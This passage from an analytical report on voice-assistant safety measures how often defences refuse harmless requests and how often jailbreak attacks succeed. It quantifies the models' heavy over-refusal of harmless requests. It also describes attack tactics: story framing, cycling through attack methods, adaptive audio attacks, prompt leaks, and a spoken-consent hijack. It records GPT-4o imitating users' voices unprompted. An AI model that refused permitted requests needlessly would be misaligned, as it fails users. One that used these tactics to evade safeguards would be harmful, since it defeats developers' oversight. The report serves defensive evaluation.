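The prompt's main drawback is that the models refused almost half of the harmless requests. Of the 200 requests, 23 got an answer from all ten models with no defence, but only two did with the prompt, so at least 98 of the 100 harmless requests went unanswered by at least one model. Feng and colleagues also found that answers came faster on average with the prompt because they were shorter, but that average covers only those two requests.

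Since the guard and the prompt miss different attacks, a developer might use both. Feng and colleagues didn't test the combination. If the guard's false alarms were unrelated to the model's refusals, the two together would refuse about 55 percent of the harmless requests.

### What the refusals would mean in everyday use

Attacks make up only a small share of what people ask an assistant, so a modest rise in the benign refusal rate can affect many more people than the attacks do. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and that the average rates from the comparison apply:

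| | No defence | VoiceShield | Protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the 100 attacks | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Refusals of the 9,900 harmless requests | 1,693 | 3,039 | 4,564 |
| Unsafe answers prevented | – | 8 | 18 |
| Harmless refusals added | – | 1,346 | 2,871 |
| Harmless refusals added per unsafe answer prevented | – | 168 | 159 |

VoiceShield refuses fewer harmless requests than the prompt does, but it also prevents fewer unsafe answers. For each unsafe answer prevented, the two defences refuse about the same number of harmless requests.

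These totals almost certainly overstate how often the models would refuse everyday requests. The harmless requests come from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. This is a good test of whether a model can tell the two apart, but it makes the harmless requests much more sensitive than usual. Even with no defence, the models refused 17 percent of them, and an assistant that refused questions about recipes or the weather that often would be nearly unusable.

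The calculation can allow for this:

harmless refusals added per unsafe answer prevented = (1 − q) · s · ΔB / (q · ΔA)

Here q is the share of requests that are attacks, and s is the share of harmless requests that are as sensitive as those in the test. ΔB is the increase in the benign refusal rate, and ΔA is the reduction in the attack success rate. The formula assumes that the defence adds no refusals of less sensitive requests. In the table, q is 1 percent and s is 100 percent. If only one harmless request in 50 were as sensitive as those in the test, the prompt would add about 57 refusals, or roughly three for every unsafe answer it prevented, instead of 2,871.

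A ratio of three to one might be acceptable for preventing instructions for a serious crime. But people with legitimate questions about drugs, violence or computer security could be refused often, while someone asking for a soup recipe would rarely notice the defence.

The test may also miss some refusals of ordinary requests. The harmless recordings used one neutral male voice in English, and their requests were plain, whereas the attacks rewrote harmful requests as role-plays or put them in a long list. A defence that learned to refuse any request involving a story would therefore look better in this test than it should. OpenAI mentions bedtime stories as a common use of ChatGPT's voice mode, and one with a villain could resemble narrative framing.

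The benign refusal rate also doesn't measure the quality of answers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an evasive or incomplete answer counts the same as a helpful one.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Once the model starts processing a request, a developer can intervene in its internal calculations without retraining it. **Activation steering** adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state:

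h′ = h + α·v

In this formula, h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at some point in the calculation, v is a direction associated with refusal, and α sets how much of v is added. A method called SARSteer finds v by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on inputs that also contain a refusal. Adding the difference to h makes the model more likely to refuse.

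SPIRIT, an **activation patching** defence, identifies the artificial neurons that react most strongly to adversarial inputs, then replaces their activity or sets it to zero. This is meant to stop the manipulated part of the signal from influencing the rest of the calculation.

SPIRIT seems best suited to recordings that an attacker has altered mathematically, because those alterations have to act through particular neurons. An attack in the form of a well-told story relies on the same model abilities as harmless fiction, so it is less clear which neurons a developer should switch off to stop it. Steering doesn't depend on finding a manipulated signal, but its direction comes from examples, so it may not work against attacks unlike them.

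The harm to ordinary users depends largely on how strong and selective the intervention is. If α is too large, the model may refuse harmless requests or give worse answers. If patching switches off neurons that also help the model understand speech, users with unclear recordings could be affected most. Feng and colleagues tested neither method, so their results can't be used to compare either one with the prompt's 46 percent benign refusal rate. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a voice model from another company usually doesn't have.

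### Safety training on speech

Developers can train the model itself to resist attacks. The survey by Feng and colleagues describes experiments in which a speech model trained on attacks made from synthetic harmful recordings became safer than a model with standard safety training. Another method, SEA, generates the internal representations that harmful inputs would produce, so developers can train on those without collecting real audio. This training takes computing time and a lot of data, and developers have to repeat at least some of it for a new model.

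Training can improve a model's defences without making it less useful to ordinary users. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by voice, it also tested permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. Correct refusals rose from 83 to 98 percent, and correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70 to 83 percent. The released model still wrongly refused 17 percent of permitted requests.

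Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has a measure that separates this kind of improvement from mere reluctance to answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of forbidden requests that the system handles safely, and F is the share of permitted requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ rises when the system gets better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones. It stays about the same when the system only becomes more reluctant, because H and F both rise.

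| System | Forbidden requests handled safely | Permitted requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, no defence | 75.5% | 17.1% | 1.64 |
| With VoiceShield | 83.5% | 30.7% | 1.48 |
| With the protective prompt | 93.6% | 46.1% | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o, identifying speakers, early version | 83% | 30% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o, identifying speakers, released version | 98% | 17% | 3.01 |

By this measure, the protective prompt mostly made the models more reluctant to answer, while OpenAI's training made GPT-4o much better at distinguishing what it should refuse. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's test covered one narrow subject without deliberate attacks, and the other figures average ten very different models. If the calculation includes only plain requests, the prompt raises d′ from 2.42 to 2.85, so it probably also helps the models recognise openly harmful requests.

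OpenAI also wanted GPT-4o to refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker is, but to answer cautiously when asked about a speaker's accent. The model's accuracy on this task rose from 60 to 84 percent. A filter that can only block or allow a request couldn't produce the cautious answer.

### What training achieved in GPT-Live

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on recordings of real users and on synthetic speech written to cover specific safety rules. Both sets were meant to be difficult. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

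| Subject | Real users: Advanced Voice Mode | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
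| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On the synthetic requests, GPT-Live-1 improved in every category, often by a lot. On real recordings, it improved clearly only on illicit behaviour and self-harm. Its mental health score didn't change, and its emotional reliance score fell slightly. OpenAI interprets good synthetic results as showing that safety training works for clear, deliberately constructed risks, but says they may not carry over to actual use. Real conversations are more ambiguous, and OpenAI describes the failures in them as subtler and less severe.

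The improvement also may not come entirely from training the voice model. OpenAI ran GPT-Live with delegation switched on, so a stronger text model could have handled some of the requests. OpenAI's description of the test with real users is unclear about whether GPT-Live received their recordings or only transcripts. If it received only transcripts, the test would miss any effect of tone or accent.

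The largest gap in the evidence is the rate of needless refusals, which OpenAI published for GPT-4o in 2024 but not for GPT-Live. A model that declined more conversations about crime would score better on illicit behaviour even if it also refused to help crime novelists. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 came from better judgement.

People who don't pay get somewhat weaker protection. On real recordings, GPT-Live-1 mini, the free version at launch, scored 0.84 on mental health and 0.92 on self-harm, compared with 0.90 and 0.96 for the paid version. The free version still did better than the small model it replaced.

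Later training doesn't always preserve earlier safety gains. GPT-Live-1.1 has powered ChatGPT's voice for paying subscribers since 15 October 2026, and OpenAI opened it to developers in November. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, the developer version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, but the ChatGPT version became significantly worse in four. The four were mental health, emotional reliance, sensitive content and violence, according to kv.by, which reports that OpenAI intends to investigate the causes. An application built on GPT-Live-1.1 may therefore behave differently from ChatGPT, even though their models share a name.

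### Checking an answer while the user hears it

An output classifier can catch a harmful answer that every earlier layer has missed, but it has very little time to check speech. A text chatbot can hold back a paragraph briefly while a classifier checks it, but when a voice assistant holds back speech, the user hears silence. GPT-4o responded in 320 milliseconds on average, so holding back one second of sound would have made the wait about four times as long.

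If the developer doesn't delay the audio, the user hears whatever the assistant produces before the classifier reacts. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a two-second reaction lets through five words. That little of a long set of instructions is nearly useless to a criminal, so a late interruption still prevents most of the harm. But it can come too late to stop a slur, which takes only one word, or to keep the assistant from starting to sing.

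Input is also harder to check with a full-duplex model. VoiceShield checked complete recordings of about six seconds, but GPT-Live can start speaking before the user has finished. A check that waits for the whole request may come too late, and one based on the first few words could block a harmless question because of how it begins.

The clearest published results for a defence that checks the audio itself concern GPT-4o's rare, unintentional imitations of the user's voice. In one recording released by OpenAI, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's. Nobody had asked for an imitation, so there was no request to refuse and no suspicious input to block.

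GPT-4o may have copied users' voices because of how it was given its normal voice. OpenAI trained the model to speak in the voice of a sample in its system prompt. The user's voice is also part of the model's input, and the model may sometimes have copied that voice instead. OpenAI used the approved voices in its training examples to discourage this, but acknowledged that unintentional copying remained a weakness. It relied on its voice classifier to end the conversation when copying occurred.

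In English, the classifier had a **recall** (the share of real deviations that it catches) of 1.0 and a **precision** (the share of its alarms that are correct) of 0.96. This doesn't mean that it would cut off 4 percent of normal conversations. Precision also depends on how common deviations are:

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

Here r is recall, π is the share of conversations with a deviation, and f is the share of normal conversations that set off a false alarm. If half of the test conversations contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean that f was about 4.2 percent. If the same classifier monitored 10,000 real conversations, one of which contained a deviation, it would catch that one and wrongly end about 417 others.

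Users would likely have noticed a false alarm rate that high, so the actual rate was probably much lower. But OpenAI didn't publish the mix of conversations in the test, so the precision figure isn't enough to work out how often ordinary users lost a call.

These figures describe a system that is due to be retired. IRIB News' *اوپنایآی دو قابلیت صوتی چتجیپیتی را حذف میکند* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will drop its Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December 2026. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for GPT-Live's live checks. Developers who build on GPT-Live-1 can also use OpenAI's custom voices, so a check like GPT-4o's would need information on which voice each application is supposed to have.

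False alarms can do more to GPT-Live users than interrupt one answer. Automated monitors can end potentially harmful conversations about biology or chemistry, and OpenAI may degrade the service for repeated abuse. A student who keeps asking about infectious diseases could face both. In some higher-risk situations involving signs of self-harm, OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. Missing a real warning sign could be far worse than sending a parent a mistaken message, so there is good reason to accept more false alarms when checking for self-harm than when checking for singing.

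### Attackers who respond to the defence

Feng and colleagues tested each defence against attacks that were not tailored to it, but a real attacker can change tactics after a refusal. Even just choosing the most successful of the six attack approaches would help an attacker, because spoken variations still succeeded against the guard 44.1 percent of the time, well above the average across all six.

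An attacker could also try all six approaches on every request. The success rate against the protective prompt would then be at least 9.8 percent, the rate for the best single approach. It could be as high as 38.6 percent, the sum of all six rates, if each approach worked on different requests. The average success rate of 6.4 percent therefore understates the risk from someone willing to spend a few minutes on each request.

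None of these results account for attackers who design a new attack around the defence. In tests on text models, adapting the attack this way raised the success rate against one trained defence from 5 to 96 percent. Feng and colleagues didn't run such tests on speech, and they call for future defences to be tested against attackers who adapt their audio. The problem is probably most serious for steering and patching on open models, where an attacker who has the weights and knows the method can factor in the defence when computing the recording.

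A company that runs its own service can monitor accounts over time, a defence that these experiments leave out. Someone who asks the same forbidden question in 20 voices leaves an obvious pattern, even if one version gets an answer. OpenAI applies the same monitoring and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models, and can act against accounts that repeatedly break its rules. But a person whose accent or poor microphone causes mistaken refusals may also repeat a question several times, and an enforcement system would have to distinguish that person from an attacker.

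## How far do voice assistants depart from their published rules?

ChatGPT's voice mode has sometimes stopped mid-reply and told a user that its guidelines prevent it from discussing a subject. "Guidelines" can refer to the developer's public policy, the system prompt, the model's trained behaviour, or the filters that run outside the model. OpenAI is responsible for all four in ChatGPT, but they can still conflict.

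| Meaning of "guidelines" | Example from ChatGPT's voice mode | How a user can learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | The assistant shouldn't imitate a real person's voice | By reading it |
| System prompt | No singing or humming | From a leak, unless OpenAI discloses it |
| Trained behaviour | Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | By asking, preferably more than once |
| External filters | Ending the conversation if the assistant's voice changes | From a short description in a system card, or by setting one off |

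An assistant can break one of these rules while following the other three, so saying that it ignored its guidelines means little without specifying which ones.

### Where the four disagree

The singing ban was an instruction in the system prompt, and the model didn't reliably follow it. The music filter that OpenAI described in August 2024 also seems not to have worked reliably. OpenAI's release note of 7 June 2025, reproduced by Devicebase (2025), lists rare "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music" among the known problems. Either the filter missed these sounds or OpenAI was no longer running it in the same form. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* reports OpenAI's admission alongside the user's story of an unprompted advertisement, and the admission makes that story easier to believe.

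Filters can also block things that no policy forbids. A Spanish learner writing as 0x4d44 describes one such case in *Losing the plot*. During an hour's walk, the assistant made up short stories and asked questions about them. After about 45 minutes, the conversation began to cut off, and a different voice announced that its guidelines didn't allow the subject. This happened roughly once a minute for the rest of the hour, although the stories were still about subjects such as scarecrows, fountains and enchanted forests.

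The different voice suggests that a filter stopped the story, rather than the model refusing to continue. The transcript also suggests this, because it contained more text than the assistant had spoken. OpenAI had acknowledged that its moderation interrupted too many non-English conversations, but that doesn't explain why the trouble began so late. 0x4d44 suspects that the model deteriorates over long sessions. This is one person's experience, and there may have been a reason for the filtering that the user couldn't see.

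Users may also run into a rule without learning that it exists. In *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, a test by the technology site Beebom shortly after the wide release in 2024, the assistant answered a request for a lullaby with "I can't sing or hum." When asked for opera or a rhyme, it said that it couldn't produce music. OpenAI had demonstrated the model singing that May, so the assistant was saying it couldn't do something that it was only forbidden to do. Beebom could only guess that copyright was the reason.

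The leaked system prompt made the prohibition clearer. In King of Computer Media's copy, it also barred the assistant from imitating a public figure, even if the user asked. OpenAI's system card from the previous month doesn't list that rule among its measures against unapproved voices. If the leak is genuine, subscribers could learn of the rule only from Pliny's post or by having a request refused.

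OpenAI's voice mode imitated leading politicians when WIRED tested it in 2024, and the company's published measures did not clearly cover this. OpenAI had anticipated impersonation, and its outside testers looked for it, but the example in its system card was a user who uploads a recording of someone and asks for a speech in that person's voice. A model can also imitate a politician as an impressionist does, by copying their phrasing, rhythm and accent while keeping an approved preset voice.

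It isn't clear whether OpenAI added the prompt's instruction about public figures before or after WIRED's test. By the time Beebom tried the assistant, it wouldn't imitate Morgan Freeman or David Attenborough, though it readily did Scottish, Indian and Chicago accents. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent*, got it to play a Californian pelican. The prompt and the voice classifier therefore restricted different things, since imitating a politician's mannerisms in an approved voice would break the prompt's instruction but could pass the classifier.

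### Did enforcement matter more than wording?

OpenAI instructed the model not to sing, but users got it to sing within weeks of the system card's publication. OpenAI also built a dedicated classifier to stop the model from using unapproved voices. In August 2024, Willison told Ars Technica that tricking the assistant into using an unapproved voice was "not going to be possible" because OpenAI had a "really robust brute force protection" against it. Tangermann quotes the remark in *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission*.

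Both behaviours were filtered by software, including singing, which had the music filter. The presence of software enforcement therefore can't explain why one rule seems to have held better than the other.

One difference is that OpenAI could define a violation more precisely for voices than for music. The voice classifier compared the output with the preset voice the user had chosen, and any other voice was a violation. A music filter has no such reference, and it has to catch an unaccompanied tune, a hum or a rap while allowing unusual speech. The voice mode produced plenty of unusual speech, such as a bedtime story for Beebom with whispers, laughter and growling, all of which were allowed.

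OpenAI also trained the model differently for the rules on voice and singing. It used audio examples to teach the model to keep to the approved voice whatever the subject. It describes training the model not to reproduce copyrighted content, but doesn't describe any training against singing in general.

Later testing suggests that much of a voice assistant's compliance can come from the model itself. GPT-Live complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation even with the system-level safeguards off, in tests that began before it had any safety training. If that result is reliable, GPT-Live didn't need a classifier to follow the policy. GPT-4o may have been different, since it sometimes copied a user's voice in testing, but its classifier, though the most visible safeguard, may not account for all of its compliance.

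The voice rule may not have held completely either. 0x4d44 reports that a different voice occasionally started to answer the assistant's questions, most noticeably when the voice was male. The classifier should have ended those conversations, perhaps after the user had heard a little of the wrong voice, but 0x4d44 doesn't say whether it did.

Known failures are also a poor measure of which rule was stronger, because some failures are more likely to be reported than others. Anyone can ask for a song and recognise the result, and a video of it is fun to share. Showing that the assistant has reproduced a particular stranger's voice takes more effort, and the result is less fun to share.

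The record therefore only partly supports the inference. An instruction alone was a weak barrier, but a filter also needs a definition of what to block, and the wording of the rule affects how good that definition can be. A filter can enforce "use the chosen voice" much more easily than "don't sing" or "don't do impressions".

OpenAI's rules for other developers have since moved towards ones that are harder to check. Developers can now create a custom voice from a written description, and OpenAI tells them not to impersonate anyone, to use only adult voices and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. It also warns that custom voices may not be unique. A classifier like the one from 2024 could check that an application keeps to its chosen voice, but that comparison wouldn't show whether the voice already sounded like a real person.

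### Why safety scores and attack rates can both be high

OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers to 93 percent of spoken test requests. Researchers have reported attacks on voice assistants that succeeded about 80 percent of the time. These figures can both be correct because they mostly come from different kinds of requests. Developers' standard safety tests consist largely of plain requests for forbidden things, while researchers studying attacks choose wording they expect to get past the assistant's refusals.

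The ten open models that Feng and colleagues compared show this without any change of model or evaluator. They gave unsafe answers to 7.1 percent of plain requests and 37.6 percent of the same requests framed as stories. A developer could report that these models were 93 percent safe, and a researcher could report an attack success rate of 38 percent. For a mixture of the two kinds of request, the rate would be:

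unsafe share = (1 − a) · u + a · v

Here a is the share of harmful requests framed as stories, u is the unsafe rate for plain requests, and v is the unsafe rate for stories. If one harmful request in ten were framed as a story, about 10 percent of all harmful requests would get an unsafe answer. Neither the developer's score nor the researcher's rate gives that result, because neither includes a.

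Scores in OpenAI's own tests depend heavily on the choice of requests. In the deliberately difficult tests for the GPT-Live launch, Advanced Voice Mode's score on illicit behaviour was far below the 93 percent from the 2024 test. The smaller model that GPT-Live-1 mini replaced scored 0.60 on illicit behaviour with recordings of real users, and 0.47 on synthetic requests about mental health. The drop from 93 percent doesn't show that the voice mode became less safe, because the 2024 test covered more subjects and an earlier version of the model.

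OpenAI warns that the later scores don't reflect how often unsafe answers occur in normal use. It says its monitoring allows it to measure that rate, but the system card doesn't include it. That rate would be the most useful number for judging how far the product departs from its rules.

Whether requests are plain or adversarial doesn't explain every disagreement between tests. In May 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode answered seven of 30 plain questions from Shen and colleagues. If the true rate had been 7 percent, as in OpenAI's test, it would have answered seven or more in only about one of 250 such experiments. The two tests used different questions and judges, and the voice mode was probably still the older cascade. Any of these differences could matter as much as whether a request is adversarial.

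### What the scores leave out

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, it scored only the text of the model's answers, except where a test required the audio itself, as with voice cloning. Scoring the text is reasonable for instructions on making a weapon, which are dangerous in any tone. But it's a poor way to check a rule about sound, because singing or an impression of a politician can look like ordinary speech in a transcript. OpenAI acknowledged that text doesn't capture background noise, sound effects or an unexpected voice.

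The gap also affects more serious rules. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because hearing it may be more evocative or harmful than reading it. A score based on text would be the same whether the assistant whispered a sentence or read it flatly. Outside testers were similarly concerned that false information could be more persuasive if the model spoke with emotion.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice is by comparing it with human speakers on a question about party preference. The study had more than 3,800 participants in American states without close Senate races. The AI's recorded clips changed opinions 78 percent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated voice as a low persuasion risk on that basis. The study is useful evidence about persuasion and shows that a developer can test how speech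 affects listeners, but it didn't test whether the assistant follows its rules.

Sometimes a transcript also omits words the assistant spoke. The assistant added the same sentence about flowers, trees and people walking their dogs to several of 0x4d44's stories. 0x4d44 thought it was part of the plot, got the quiz answers wrong, and later couldn't find the sentence in the transcript. OpenAI may use better transcripts in its own tests. It reports that it evaluated GPT-Live's responses for safety but doesn't specify whether it scored how they sounded.

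The second blind spot is the model's age. Until July 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, while the text chatbot in the same app had switched to newer models several times. In April, Willison (2026) observed that many people probably didn't realise this, since it feels as though the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one. The voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. It had earlier given Beebom the date October 2023, so OpenAI may have updated it, though models aren't always right about their cutoffs.

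A safety report on GPT-5 therefore didn't describe ChatGPT's voice mode, which was much closer to GPT-4o. The difference in behavior could have been substantial, since GPT-5 Thinking complied with the Model Spec much more often than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests.

GPT-Live has narrowed this gap by delegating to newer text models, as Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports. But OpenAI plans to keep replacing the background model, and the scores published at launch will apply a little less with each replacement. Subscribers who use the camera still get the older voice mode.

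Outside checks have similar gaps. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed GPT-4o for OpenAI after its text-only release. METR used 86 tasks in areas such as programming and cybersecurity, and Apollo tested whether the model could scheme against its overseers. Neither assessment covered speech. OpenAI's testers spoke to GPT-Live with the surrounding safeguards off. This is a good way to examine the model's training, but it can't show how the assistant would respond to a ChatGPT user. SafeBreach tested Gemini's voice assistant as Google had released it, but looked for ways to hijack it, not at whether it followed Google's rules.

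### How much does a song prove?

OpenAI could reasonably reply that a voice assistant singing a harmless song is weak evidence of how it handles dangerous requests, because the company protects against those more strongly, with rules that users and developers can't override and monitors that can end a call. A developer may have failed to stop the assistant from singing "Happy Birthday" because preventing it was a lower priority.

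The current voice mode partly supports this reply. When a connected app needs approval for an action, OpenAI requires the user to give it with on-screen controls rather than by voice. The interface enforces that rule, so persuading the voice model isn't enough to get around it. The rule also blocks the attack SafeBreach used against Gemini, in which a spoken yes to one question counted as a yes to another. The protection still depends on the user reading the screen before approving.

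Voice assistants don't necessarily protect dangerous subjects more strongly than others. For GPT-4o, OpenAI listed four layers of restriction on copyrighted content and only two on harmful content. The two layers may still protect better if each is stronger, and OpenAI had much more experience with harmful text than with singing. But Advanced Voice Mode also had weak results on illicit behaviour, so its failures weren't limited to songs.

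The singing case does show that instructions in a system prompt can fail, and many businesses put their own rules there. A clinic might tell its telephone assistant not to discuss one patient's appointments with another patient. That rule matters far more than a ban on singing, but the model's developer may have provided no training or filter for it. If the clinic hasn't restricted the assistant's access to appointment records, the instruction may be the only thing keeping a persuasive caller from getting them.
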